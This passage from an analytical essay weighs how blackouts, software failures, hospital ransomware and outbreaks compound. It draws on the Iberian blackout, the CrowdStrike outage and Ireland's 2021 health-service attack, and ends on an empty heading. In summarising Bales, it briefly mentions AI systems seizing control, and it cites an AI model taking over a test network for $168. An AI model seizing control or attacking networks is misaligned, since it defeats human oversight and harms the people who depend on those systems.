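Internet traffic redirected away from a failed area can be sent to another area that has also failed. Shreedhar and colleagues simulated a cascade that disabled four metropolitan areas at once, and 7 to 40 percent of the monitored addresses in each area switched first to one of the other three.

### The Iberian blackout

On April 28, 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, attributes the blackout to several technical failures in voltage control, with no single root cause.

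Generators disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high, to protect their equipment. Some of those that disconnected had been helping to hold the voltage down, so their loss pushed it higher and made others disconnect. Between 12:32:57 and 12:33:17 p.m., three groups of generators in Spain disconnected, removing about 2,000 megawatts of generation. That was about 8 percent of the 25,638 megawatts of demand that went unserved in Spain, according to Digital Substation. Four seconds later, Spain had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco.

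The operators had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but they had to switch it on by hand and didn't have time. Automatic systems cut off some customers to reduce the load, but this could not stop a blackout that began with excessive voltage. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

The failure spread from electricity to communications, though backup power limited it. Shreedhar and colleagues report that data centres in both countries kept running, but traffic at four major internet exchanges fell by 33 to 70 percent. Many users and smaller networks presumably had no backup power. The disruption also reached networks in Morocco and Angola that relied on Iberian connections. The industry standard requires data centres to store 12 hours of fuel, so a Spanish centre with only that amount and no deliveries would have been offline for the last 4 hours of the blackout.

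Outside Spain and Portugal, the blackout briefly cut power to a small area of southern France but did not disturb the rest of the European grid. The links that could have carried the failure further disconnected within seconds. This left Spain and Portugal without outside help when they most needed it, but it also protected their neighbours.

### The CrowdStrike failure

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that disabled 8.5 million Windows computers. These were fewer than 1 percent of all Windows devices (Doan and Day, 2024), but many belonged to large organisations that millions of people relied on, including airlines, hospitals and banks.

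The insurer Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage disrupted one in four Fortune 500 companies, including every airline on the list. It estimated their direct losses at $5.4 billion, an average of $43.6 million per affected company, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). CRN's *CrowdStrike-Microsoft Outage To Cost $44M Per Fortune 500 Company* reports that health care accounted for $1.94 billion and banking for $1.15 billion. These figures are rough because Parametrix produced them within days, and they exclude smaller companies and most of the world. Insurance covered little of the damage, according to estimates reported by Gorelick (2024).

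The computers failed from a common cause. Each had installed the same update and would have failed even if all the others had kept working. The failures then cascaded as organisations without working computers could not serve their customers. Generators did not help because the machines still had electricity, and a spare computer running the same software was likely to fail too. A widely used AI service could become a similar common cause.

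Recovery was fairly quick, with more than 97 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors, the programs it runs on customers' machines, back online by July 24, according to ITPro's *Millions of devices bricked and $5.4 billion in losses*. CrowdStrike was trying to help its customers recover, but an attacker who reached as many computers through a supplier could try to prevent recovery.

### Feedback through repair

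In these three events, phones and internet connections failed for lack of electricity, but none of the accounts describes their loss then disabling more of the power supply, which is the feedback that Buldyrev and colleagues' model depends on. In the Iberian collapse, failures did cause further failures, but within the power system. Three events are too few to rule out a sudden mutual collapse of two networks. Still, the evidence that power failures disable other services is much stronger than the evidence that the loss of those services disables more of the grid.

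Feedback between power and telecommunications failures may be more likely during repairs, because grid operators and repair crews have to communicate. ENTSO-E's recommendations for restoring power after a blackout include communication as well as generators that can start without outside electricity. A telecommunications failure can prolong a blackout by slowing the people restoring power, even if it doesn't shut down any power stations.

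Suppose an attack cuts power for 10 hours and data centres have enough backup fuel for 12. None of them goes offline. If a separate cyberattack extends the outage to 15 hours by disrupting the repair crews' communications, every data centre that doesn't receive more fuel is down for 3 hours. Neither attack alone would have taken a data centre offline, so all 3 hours of downtime are an interaction effect.

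## When a cyberattack and an outbreak coincide

Health workers can contain an outbreak only after somebody notices it, and noticing now depends on computers. A laboratory identifies an infection, its system sends the result to the patient's doctor and to a public health office, and the office looks for similar cases nearby. A cyberattack that disrupts any of these steps can delay the warning while the infection spreads. Cyberattacks can also reduce the number of patients a hospital can treat and interrupt the supply of blood or medicines.

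An outbreak, in turn, makes a cyberattack more dangerous. A hospital without computers needs more staff to keep running, because people have to write out drug charts and carry test results between floors. During an outbreak, some staff are ill and the rest have more patients. Younger staff are also unfamiliar with working on paper, according to FDD (2026), a Washington research institute.

Suppose a cyberattack forces a hospital to work on paper, which makes every task take 20 percent longer, and an outbreak keeps 15 percent of its staff at home. With the cyberattack alone, the hospital can do 83 percent of its normal work (1 divided by 1.2). With the outbreak alone, it can do 85 percent. With both, it can do 71 percent (0.85 divided by 1.2). If its patients need 80 percent of normal capacity, the hospital can cope with either problem but not both. The combined loss of 29 percent is slightly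 less than the sum of the two separate losses, but the harm compounds because capacity falls below what patients need.

### An illustrative model

In the invented city, people died because ransomware had closed beds that an outbreak needed. A fuller model, also with invented numbers, adds spare capacity and late detection. In a normal month, a region has 500 severely ill patients and 800 beds for them. Five percent die with hospital care, and 40 percent die without it. With N patients and B beds, the number of deaths is

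$$D = 0.05N + 0.35\,\max(0,\; N - B)$$

because 5 percent of patients die even with a bed, and going without one adds another 35 percentage points. The cyberattack closes 200 beds, and the outbreak raises the number of severe patients to 1,000.

| Situation | Severe patients | Beds | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal month | 500 | 800 | 25 |
| Cyberattack alone | 500 | 600 | 25 |
| Outbreak alone | 1,000 | 800 | 120 |
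| Both | 1,000 | 600 | 190 |
| Both, outbreak doubles before detection | 1,500 | 600 | 390 |
| Both, all severe patients double before detection | 2,000 | 600 | 590 |

The cyberattack alone closes beds that nobody was using, so it adds no deaths. The outbreak alone adds 95 deaths to the normal 25, and the two together add 165. The interaction effect is therefore 70 deaths, which is the 200 closed beds multiplied by 0.35. It is zero when 600 or fewer people need a bed, and it stays at 70 once 800 or more do.

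Late detection can cause far more deaths than closed beds. If the cyberattack also delays the response until the number of severe patients has doubled again, to 2,000, deaths reach 590. The delay adds 400 deaths to the interaction effect, raising it from 70 to 470. Even if all the beds reopened before the patients arrived, 520 people would still die.

The number of ordinary patients stays at 500, so the outbreak patients must triple, from 500 to 1,500, for the total to reach 2,000. If they only double, the total is 1,500 and 390 people die.

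How long this takes depends on the doubling time. If cases double every t days, a delay of d days multiplies them by

$$2^{d/t}$$

If cases double every four days, a 12-day delay means eight times as many cases. At that rate, the tripling in the model would take a little over six days. If cases doubled every 12 days instead, the same delay would only double them.

This calculation assumes that the outbreak keeps growing at the same rate and that an earlier response would have stopped it just as quickly. Outbreaks often slow down because people stay at home when they see others fall ill. A computer failure also delays the response only if nobody raises the alarm another way. A doctor who sees several patients with the same strange illness can phone a public health office. The pattern is harder to notice when the patients are in ten different hospitals, and a working reporting system could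 save the most time then.

### Deaths during hospital cyberattacks

The model assumes that a cyberattack on hospitals with spare beds kills nobody. The best available study, *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), suggests that this is too optimistic. It uses records from Medicare, the American public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. An earlier version (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) describes 74 ransomware attacks that affected 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. The study compares these hospitals with others in the same state but outside the local area. None of the hospital characteristics it observed consistently predicted when an attack would come, so the timing was close to random.

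According to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), the number of patients fell by 17 to 24 percent in the first week of a ransomware attack and recovered within three weeks. The model's loss of a quarter of its beds is just above that range. Among patients already admitted when an attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34 to 38 percent.

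The earlier version gives a wider range of estimates. Its main comparison found an increase of 0.77 percentage points, or about 21 percent, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7 percent of the time. A comparison with hospitals attacked later put the increase at 36 percent. In the 31 most disruptive attacks, the increase was between 36 and 55 percent. However, the researchers found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some of the patients who died in hospital might have died soon afterwards anyway, or the 30-day figures may be too imprecise to show the effect. Ransomware attacks probably increase deaths among hospital patients, but by how much is uncertain.

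Short attacks may do much less harm. WannaCry disrupted 80 hospital trusts in England in May 2017, according to *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, but a researcher stopped it the same evening. The analysis found no difference in mortality during the week of the attack.

Neighbouring hospitals also limit the harm. McGlave and colleagues found that they took in nearly all the emergency patients who would have gone to the attacked hospital, with no increase in deaths among their own patients. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examined this extra work. In May 2021, ransomware disrupted four hospitals in San Diego County that normally handled about a quarter of the region's inpatients. The disruption lasted four weeks. The study compared 19,857 visits to two nearby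 emergency departments in each of the four-week periods before, during and after the attack.

Ambulance arrivals at the two departments rose by 35 percent. The median wait for a treatment room went from 21 to 31 minutes, and the number of patients who left without seeing a clinician rose from 158 to 360. Confirmed strokes, which are among the most urgent cases, increased from 22 to 47, but staff took no longer to scan these patients.

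The study had no comparison group elsewhere. Visits rose from 218 a day to 251 during the attack but were still at 239 a day in the month after. Some of the increase may therefore have had another cause, such as people returning to hospitals as the pandemic eased.

During a severe outbreak, neighbouring hospitals may have no room for patients from a hospital hit by a cyberattack. The closest available evidence comes from Vermont, where ransomware hit the University of Vermont Health Network in October 2020. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) found that when enough of an area's intensive care beds were full, excess deaths tended to follow two to six weeks later. According to SC Media's *CISA*, the affected hospitals reached this level of strain sooner than others and stayed there longer. Becker's Hospital Review's *Early CISA findings suggest link between ransomware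 and patient mortality* reports that other hospitals were too busy to take their patients.

This is the interaction in the model, observed in real hospitals. But the evidence comes from only one hospital network, and the risk of deaths is inferred from the strain on beds. CISA calls its analysis of the pandemic preliminary. Josh Corman, an adviser to the agency, also thought the findings might hold without the pandemic. If so, the outbreak may have contributed less than the timing suggests.

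### Attacks on laboratories and suppliers

An attack on a supplier can interrupt care at hospitals whose own computers still work. In February 2024, ransomware disabled Change Healthcare, a company that processes insurance claims and prescriptions for a large part of the American health system. Pharmacies had trouble checking patients' insurance coverage, and many hospitals and clinics lost much of their income for weeks. Spare beds do not protect against this kind of failure, which in an outbreak could delay antiviral drugs or antibiotics and leave clinics short of money just when they needed extra staff. The effect on patients' health is harder to measure because there is no obvious group of hospitals to compare against.

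Later in 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, which runs laboratories for London hospitals. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of 170 incidents of patient harm from cancelled transfusions and operations, and one confirmed death.

A review published in September 2026 covers 59 studies of attacks in 13 countries, along with posts on the discussion site Reddit. It lists 316 harms and identifies two groups of patients at particular risk. One group, which includes people with strokes or major injuries, cannot wait even a few hours for care. The other, which includes people with cancer or diabetes, depends on digital systems and can deteriorate quickly when those fail. More than half of the harms (184) come from Reddit posts, which clinicians checked for relevance but could not investigate individually.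 The list is useful for planning which services to protect, but hospitals can't use it to estimate how often each harm will occur.

### The attack on Ireland's health service

The closest natural experiment took place in Ireland during the Covid-19 pandemic. Early on May 14, 2021, criminals activated ransomware called Conti inside the computers of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which provides the country's public health care. The HSE switched off all its systems to stop the attack spreading. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review the HSE commissioned, describes what followed. Staff lost access to patient records, laboratory systems, X-ray archives and email. That morning, 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled at least some services. Public radiotherapy stopped at all five centres, but emergency care and ambulances continued.

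Disease reporting stopped as well. The Health Protection Surveillance Centre (HPSC) normally counted Covid-19 cases from results that laboratories and public health offices sent to a national system. The HSE shut that system down as a precaution, although the attackers had not damaged it. Many of the laboratories and offices had no working computers for weeks, according to HPSC's *Reporting on epidemiology of COVID-19 from the national Computerised Infectious Disease Reporting* (2021).

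Staff found other ways to count outbreaks and cases. From May 14 to June 28, regional offices recorded significant outbreaks by hand and sent them to the centre every day (written answer, Oireachtas, 2021). HPSC estimated daily cases from the HSE's Covid-19 tracking software. Test centres accepted people without appointments because the booking system was down (Today FM, *Coronavirus*, 2021). Officials reported no Covid-19 deaths for 12 days, then announced that there had been eight (Cox, in *Covid*).

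Normal reporting resumed on September 2, 111 days after the attack, once staff had entered a backlog of about 75,000 cases. The official total then fell by about 1,700, or roughly 2 percent of the backlog, so the improvised count had been close. But under the interim arrangements, HPSC did not resume its weekly outbreak report until August 19, and the tracking data were too limited for it to report which cases had gone to hospital.

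Hospital staff also improvised, writing laboratory requests by hand and delivering them on foot, which made delays and errors more likely. For *A resilient workforce*, Moore, Khurshid and colleagues (2023) held eight focus groups with 36 staff, who described setting up Gmail accounts, sending messages on WhatsApp and reconstructing radiotherapy plans from memory. Private hospitals treated some cancer patients, and when public radiotherapy resumed, staff worked weekends to make up for missed sessions. Services that still kept paper records had much less trouble.

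This exhausted staff who had already worked through four waves of Covid-19. Participants found the attack more stressful than the cumulative effect of the pandemic, and one described working more than 16 hours a day. The researchers deliberately recruited from the services that the attack had affected most, so other staff may have had an easier time. But PwC also reports that managers identified a risk of burnout and introduced rotas. In a longer emergency, a health service could not keep relying on overtime to make up for the loss of its computers.

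The HSE refused to pay a ransom of almost $20 million, but the attackers posted a working decryption key anyway, six days after the attack. Recovery was still slow. A month after the attack, staff had decrypted only about 47 percent of the servers. They finished on September 21, after 130 days, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022). PwC says the HSE had no list of which clinical systems to restore first, and thinks it highly likely that recovery would have taken considerably longer without the key. The attack cost the HSE €51 million in 2021, excluding staff time and the costs of independently run public hospitals.

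Ireland is much weaker evidence about deaths from an overwhelmed hospital system, because few people needed a hospital bed for Covid-19 at the time. The evening before the attack, hospitals had 99 patients with confirmed infections, including 36 in critical care, according to the HSE's *COVID-19 Daily Operations Update* (2021). Adult critical care units also had 26 free beds. At the peak in January, hospitals had about 2,000 patients with confirmed infections. Ireland's situation was therefore close to the model's scenario of a cyberattack without an outbreak, in which spare capacity absorbs most of the damage.

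The epidemic was not growing quickly either. Hospitals had 101 Covid-19 patients five days after the attack and 101 again about a week later. When cases are level, a 12-day delay in detection adds almost nothing to the size of the outbreak. The same gaps in reporting would have done far more harm if cases had been doubling every four days.

Ireland also had more than a year's experience with the disease. It had tests, contact tracers, and vaccines that had already sharply reduced deaths. The software that replaced the national reporting system existed because of the pandemic. After a deliberate release of an unfamiliar pathogen, doctors might have no test at first, and no tracking system would be ready.

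No one has a reliable figure for the deaths that the attack caused. Covid-19 had already led hospitals to cancel many appointments, and the Comptroller and Auditor General found it difficult to separate the attack's effects from the pandemic's. The HSE told Lynch (2022, *Rise in NIMS reporting following cyberattack impact*) that reports to the national incident system rose sharply after the initial impact. The rise could mean that more patients were harmed, or that staff were catching up on reports they had been unable to file.

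### Coincidence, opportunism and planned attacks

The timing of the Irish attack looks like a coincidence. The attackers got in on March 18, when an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet, and activated the ransomware eight weeks later, long after the winter peak. Nothing in PwC's account suggests that they chose the date because of Covid-19.

Other criminals did exploit the pandemic. Documents obtained by journalists and police, and cited by McGlave and colleagues, show that large ransomware groups such as Trickbot deliberately targeted health care during the pandemic. In early 2020, ransomware forced Brno University Hospital, one of the Czech Republic's main Covid-19 testing centres, to shut down its computers and postpone operations. *Health Care Cybersecurity Challenges and Solutions Under the Climate of COVID-19* also lists attacks that year on the World Health Organization, the US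 health department and medical supply chains.

The number of ransomware attacks on American health care providers more than doubled between 2016 and 2021, probably only partly because attackers took advantage of Covid-19. Hospitals also adopted insecure systems for remote appointments during the pandemic, and ransomware was becoming more common in general.

The 74 cyberattacks on US hospitals that McGlave and colleagues studied amount to about one a month. At that rate, a four-month outbreak would almost certainly overlap with an attack on a hospital somewhere in the country, even if no attacker tried to exploit the outbreak. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* reports that nearly 75 percent of ransomware attacks on hospitals affected care in some way.

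The chance is much smaller for any one place. About 4 percent of American hospitals suffered a ransomware attack in those six years, and about a quarter of local hospital markets were affected. If those disruptions were spread evenly over time, a local market would have roughly a 1 in 70 chance of disruption in any given four-month period. When an attack and an outbreak did coincide, hospitals elsewhere would therefore usually be free to help, unless the outbreak was national.

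Unlike in the other two cases, the attacker in a planned joint attack can choose both the place and the time. This case is also the least likely of the three, since one group would need to be able to carry out both kinds of attack, and serious biological attacks are already very rare. Recovery could take longer than it did in Ireland. Criminal gangs have a reason to keep files recoverable, because otherwise nobody would pay for them, but a group that wanted people to die would have no reason to supply a decryption key.

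In the first days, officials may not know whether the cyberattack and the outbreak were planned together or coincided by chance. Hospitals can start moving patients to places with free beds and counting cases by telephone before investigators find out, because patients need both either way.

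## Whether repeated crises could end in lasting collapse

Repeated crises could end in lasting collapse only if they damaged a society's ability to recover. A society that recovers fully each time can go through any number of crises like the 2021 cyberattack on Ireland's health service, which took about four months to restore its computers, or the Iberian blackout, after which Spain had its electricity back within 16 hours.

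A simple model with invented numbers shows why. Let C be a society's response capacity just before a crisis, as a share of normal. The crisis destroys a share d of that capacity, and before the next one the society repairs a share g of whatever is missing. It then enters the next crisis with

$$C_{\text{next}} = 1 - (1-g)\,[1 - (1-d)\,C]$$

If each crisis destroys 20 percent of the society's remaining capacity and the society then repairs half of the total shortfall, capacity falls from 100 percent to 90, 86 and 84, then settles at about 83. If it repairs only a tenth of the shortfall each time, capacity settles at about 36 percent. Life would be much worse, but capacity would stop falling because a tenth of such a large shortfall would replace what each crisis destroys.

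In this model, capacity keeps falling only if g also falls. Suppose that repair stops whenever a crisis leaves capacity below 60 percent, because too few working institutions remain to organise it. An ordinary crisis takes the society at 83 percent down to 67 percent, and the society recovers. A larger crisis that destroys 30 percent of its remaining capacity takes it down to 58 percent, so repair stops, and each ordinary crisis after that removes another fifth of what is left. The same large crisis would have left an undamaged society at 70 percent and able to recover. This is how a modest trigger could have the effect that Kasirzadeh describes. Nobody has shown that a real country has such a threshold, and help from abroad could rescue a country that did.

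### How one crisis could weaken the response to the next

Bales suggests four ways harms from AI could reduce a society's ability to deal with challenges of any kind. The harms could exhaust the society's capacity, weaken its social contract, go unaddressed by elites who are insulated from them, or degrade what the public knows and believes.

Exhaustion has the best evidence. Bales points to Covid-19 in Britain, which took up much of the time of government, doctors and scientists, and left hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks. The incident response firms that turned victims away in October 2026 are a smaller example. But both shortages occurred during an emergency, and a lasting collapse would need the shortage to continue afterwards. Bales also cites research on disaster fatigue, in which repeated disasters wear down a community's resilience. Part of that research is a case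 study of the Blue Mountains in Australia, which is weak evidence about how a whole country would behave.

Research on single disasters is more encouraging. From the 1960s onwards, Enrico Quarantelli and other sociologists at the US Disaster Research Center studied hundreds of floods, earthquakes and similar events. They found that panic and looting were rare, and that survivors did much of the early rescue work themselves. The Irish hospital staff who rebuilt treatment plans from memory fit this pattern. But neighbours can see what needs doing after an earthquake, whereas most volunteers can't help with a cyberattack, and visiting a sick neighbour during an epidemic can spread the disease.

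The argument about the social contract begins with unemployment and inequality. Drawing on work by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, Bales argues that rising inequality makes more people compete for elite positions. Those who fail have a reason to overthrow the existing elite, and they can recruit others who feel left behind. The resulting conflict weakens the state. Cyberattacks and outbreaks have little part in this process, which would take years, but they could still damage the social contract if a government repeatedly failed to protect people or pay their pensions.

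Terrorist attacks have often increased public support for governments at first. President George W. Bush's approval rating in Gallup's polls rose from 51 to 90 percent within two weeks of September 11, 2001, then fell below 60 percent by early 2003. Spain's government gained no such support after the Madrid train bombings in March 2004, which it blamed on the Basque group ETA while evidence pointed to jihadists. It lost an election three days after the attack, though the Iraq war had already made it unpopular with many voters.

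Cyberattacks may be worse for trust, because the victim can look careless. Ryan Shandler and Miguel Alberto Gomez studied German opinion after ransomware hit a Düsseldorf hospital in 2020, and found that exposure to cyberattacks reduced confidence in the government. Approval ratings and surveys taken shortly after an attack can't show what a tenth attack would do. Support for the government is probably less likely to rally again if people conclude that it should have learned from the last attack.

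Bales's argument about elite inaction is plausible for unemployment but fits attacks less well. Bales reasons that people who can afford private hospitals and gated communities notice less of the harm and have less reason to stop it. But private hospitals buy the same software as public ones, and the failures of 2024 and 2026 hit airlines, a large bank and the National Security Agency. Congress was questioning officials within a week of the November outages. Britain's benefits system fits the argument better, because the people who decide its computer budget seldom depend on its payments, and the government had tolerated known weaknesses there and elsewhere for years.

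The remaining worry is that disinformation leaves people believing false things and distrusting true ones, so they cannot agree on what is wrong or what to do about it. Bales concedes that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far. There is more evidence of harm in places already at war. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, 75 percent of United Nations peacekeepers report that disinformation affects their safety. That figure measures peacekeepers' perceptions and provides little evidence about countries at peace.

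These effects could feed one another. In one of Bales's examples, disinformation disrupts society and so raises unemployment, which alienates people and makes them more receptive to disinformation. Whether such a loop keeps growing depends on how much each round adds, as it does when attacks inspire other attacks. However, Bales notes that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. The attacks of autumn 2026 have already persuaded some organisations to repair old weaknesses.

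Even if all four effects were strong, Bales's main argument would still end with a few people or states holding extreme power, competing AI systems making most important decisions, or AI systems seizing control, rather than with a society too damaged to rebuild. Bales mentions greater vulnerability to a pandemic or nuclear war only in a footnote. A permanent dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe by Bales's definition even if it were very good at restoring electricity, but repeated attacks would contribute to it mainly by giving governments a reason to take emergency powers and keep them.

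### Uncertain attribution and retaliation

A government's response can do far more damage than the attack. The September 11 attacks killed almost 3,000 people. The United States went on to invade Iraq, which had no part in the attacks, over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have. That war killed well over 100,000 people. American institutions were working normally when they decided to invade, with no exhausted hospitals or failed power grid to deal with.

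Retaliation is most dangerous when it brings major powers into conflict with one another. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* models how a smaller war could lead to one between great powers:

$$P = R_{\text{conflict}} \times R_{\text{involvement}} \times R_{\text{escalation}} \times (1 - R_{\text{de-escalation}})$$

The risk of war between great powers can be estimated by multiplying how often smaller conflicts occur, how often great powers join them on opposing sides, how often this creates pressure to escalate, and how often the powers fail to relieve that pressure. A small drop in the success rate of diplomacy can therefore raise the risk a lot. If de-escalation works 99 percent of the time and AI reduces this to 98 percent, the failure rate rises from 1 to 2 percent and the risk of war doubles.

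The sceptics' best evidence is that the Cold War produced dozens of proxy conflicts but no direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. If there were 30 such conflicts, that record is statistically compatible with a substantial risk of direct war, up to about 10 percent in each. The paper attributes the record to successful management of a high risk. Between 1977 and 1984, for example, American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, and staff had to assess every one. Leaders usually had hours to decide, direct contact with the other side, some distance from their proxies' actions, and a shared understanding of which moves could lead to nuclear war.

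AI could weaken these restraints. Someone could use a deepfake, a convincing fabricated image or recording, to invent a provocation or hide who was responsible for a real one, and leaders could have less time to check. A cyberattack on a power grid during such a crisis would be hard to attribute in time. But AI could also improve early warning, and new standards for labelling the origin of images could make fakes easier to detect. According to the paper, proxy conflicts are somewhat likely to make great-power war more probable as AI advances, though the increase may be small.

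Uncertainty about the attacker can also prevent a war, because a government that doesn't know whom to blame has a reason to wait. A leader who confidently blames the wrong party is therefore probably more dangerous than one who is unsure. The paper makes a related point about Russia's proxies in eastern Ukraine, which let it pursue limited aims from 2014 to 2022 without a wider confrontation. Escalation between Russia and NATO came after Russia gave up the deniability its proxies provided and invaded openly.

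Terrorism is the clearest example of harm that leads to more harm. About nine in ten terrorist attacks, and 98 percent of deaths from terrorism, occur in countries already in conflict, where attacks are five to six times deadlier than in peaceful countries. Violence weakens the state, and weak states help terrorist groups survive, according to research that tried to separate cause from effect. Fighters also learn from wars elsewhere. Mexican cartel members have reportedly tried to train in Ukraine, although cartel drone attacks in Mexico, which rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, began increasing before those attempts.

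*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* concludes that more conflict would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. It does not model how its pathways interact, so adding its separate estimates would understate the total risk where one pathway strengthens another and double-count risk where both depend on the spread of AI. It leaves open which error is larger.

### Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario

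A thought experiment by Kasirzadeh, set in 2040, gives the most complete account of how accumulated harm could end in collapse. In it, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc, surveillance is everywhere, and fabricated media have made rational public debate nearly impossible. An attack then sets off the following sequence.

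| Link in the scenario | Nearest precedent | What the scenario assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once | Hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours in 2015 | Success against many different grids on the same day |
| Blackouts cover whole continents and affect billions | India's 2012 blackout affected over 600 million people, mostly for less than a day | Failures far larger than any so far |
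| Financial markets collapse | Many crashes, none of them caused by a blackout | AI has already made markets unstable |
| Protests and riots spread | Widespread looting in New York's 1977 blackout, very little in 2003 | Disinformation has already turned people against each other |
| AI systems fail in health care and communications | The faulty CrowdStrike update disabled computers at hospitals and airlines | Failures that continue and worsen the others |
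| International cooperation breaks down and regional conflicts become larger wars | The First World War grew out of a regional conflict | A blackout and its effects can start or widen wars |
| Civilisation collapses and may never recover | None | The damage is permanent |

Most of the links have happened in some form, but on a much smaller scale and for separate reasons. The table includes no case in which one link caused the next. Spain and Portugal had a national blackout in 2025 without a financial crash or riots, but power returned before people ran short of most things. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how long the power stays off, which Kasirzadeh does not specify. A day without electricity across three continents would be a historic disaster, but governments could recover from it. After a month, large numbers of people would lack clean water and medicine, and the later links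 would be much more plausible.

The opening attack would also be hard to carry out. Power companies on different continents use different equipment and procedures, so an attacker would need to succeed against many of them separately or exploit something they share, such as a supplier. Grids can also disconnect from each other within seconds, as they did around Spain.

If each of the seven links had an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have a 21 percent chance of happening. At 50 percent each, the chance would be less than 1 percent. These figures apply only to this story, and other sequences could lead to the same end. In the scenario's background, for instance, small laboratories are using AI to make pathogens deadlier, but no pathogen appears in the final sequence. An epidemic during the blackout would have made the crises interact much more strongly,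 because hospitals would have lost power just as they filled with patients.

### Whether the collapse would be permanent

One of two objections Kasirzadeh answers is that civilisations have collapsed before, and nobody equates those collapses with human extinction or unrecoverable decline. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more tightly connected than any past civilisation, so a failure in one region can quickly become global, as Covid-19 did.

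This explains how a collapse could spread, but the objection was about recovery, and Covid-19 is a poor example for Kasirzadeh on that point. It reached nearly every country and killed millions of people, yet most economies were growing again within two years. International connections also helped to end the emergency, because companies could share research and ship vaccines across borders. A stronger reply would be that past collapses were regional and left other societies intact, while a global one would leave nobody outside to help. That is a good reason to expect a slower recovery, but an argument for no recovery would also have to explain why survivors with books, tools and farmland could not rebuild over several generations.

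The other objection is that the accumulative model is too complex and unpredictable to be useful, because nobody can track the combined effect of many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is an advantage because it reflects how the world works and can guide the development of systems that monitor critical thresholds and look for early signs of instability. Simulations could then test and refine the hypothesis.

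That is a fair defence of doing the research, but the model is not yet useful for assessing risk, because monitoring requires knowing which quantities to watch and what level is dangerous. Kasirzadeh lists how to identify early warning signals among the open questions. These signals may be hard to find, since losses in the model of two dependent networks looked ordinary until shortly before everything failed. For now the hypothesis can explain almost any outcome. A collapse would count as confirmation, and a run of crises followed by recovery would count as one of the temporary improvements that Kasirzadeh includes in the path towards catastrophe.

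### The sceptics' case

Past cyberattacks have cost much less than many people expected. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) collects estimates for 24 cyber catastrophes since 1998, defined as attacks that affected many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* gives a total of $326.4 billion for 1998 to 2024, which is about $12 billion a year, or roughly one ten-thousandth of what the world economy now produces. Johansmeyer's *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes* attributes a small part of the losses, $40 billion over 26 years, to states.

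Forecast losses have been much larger. In 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London published a scenario in which an attack on the financial system costs the world $3.5 trillion over five years, more than ten times the total for all the catastrophes in The Loop's figure. Johansmeyer is skeptical of such predictions because they extrapolate so far from so little data.

Johansmeyer's own data are also poor, as Johansmeyer acknowledges. They consist of 93 estimates from 20 sources, several of which are popular articles listing the worst computer viruses. Ten of the 24 events have only one estimate, or several identical ones that may share an origin. Even so, the total would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion that economies absorbed these losses. The data are less informative about compounding because they cover economic losses event by event. They exclude large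 attacks on a single victim and do not count deaths, such as those in overcrowded hospitals.

Lawson (2026), in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, argues that warnings of disaster can themselves be dangerous. Officials and commentators used the 25th anniversary of September 11 to warn of AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks, and several repeated the 9/11 Commission's verdict that the government had suffered a "failure of imagination". Lawson replies that imaginations had been overactive before the attacks. American security experts in the 1990s also worried about cyberterrorism and biological weapons, and these worries helped distract them from the terrorists who later hijacked four airliners.

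The history is a good reason not to concentrate on the most spectacular threat, and an even stronger reason not to concentrate on scenarios that need several such threats at once. It is weaker evidence about the threats themselves, since attackers in 1999 had none of today's tools. Attention to one danger also doesn't have to mean neglecting another if the same hospital beds or backup generators help with both.

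The sceptics can also cite Bales, whose argument deliberately omits most of the ways AI could help. Bales accepts in a footnote that a full evaluation would have to show that AI's benefits will not prevent the harms, but says there is no space to discuss this. Bales also acknowledges in another footnote that AI might increase governments' capacity. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that the harms will dominate.

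The best objection to relying on the past record is that past losses came from fewer and less capable attackers. Russian military intelligence carried out NotPetya, a 2017 attack that the White House estimated to have cost $10 billion. In December 2026, an AI model could take over a well-defended test network for $168. Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* warns that disruptions could set off a chain reaction across the economy. The past record cannot rule out such a chain reaction, because it includes no period when so many people could attack so cheaply.

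More attacks of the same kind would not be enough to cause collapse. If cyber catastrophes became a hundred times as costly each year, they would cost about $1.2 trillion, or roughly 1 percent of the world economy. That would be very painful, but countries have recovered from worse recessions. Collapse would require much more severe attacks or much stronger interactions between them. Interactions grow roughly with the square of the frequency of attacks. If they caused 1 percent of losses today, a tenfold increase in attacks would raise their share to about 9 percent. The sceptics' figures are therefore a good guide if attacks become somewhat more frequent, but they become less reliable as frequency rises further.

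### What 272 experts were asked

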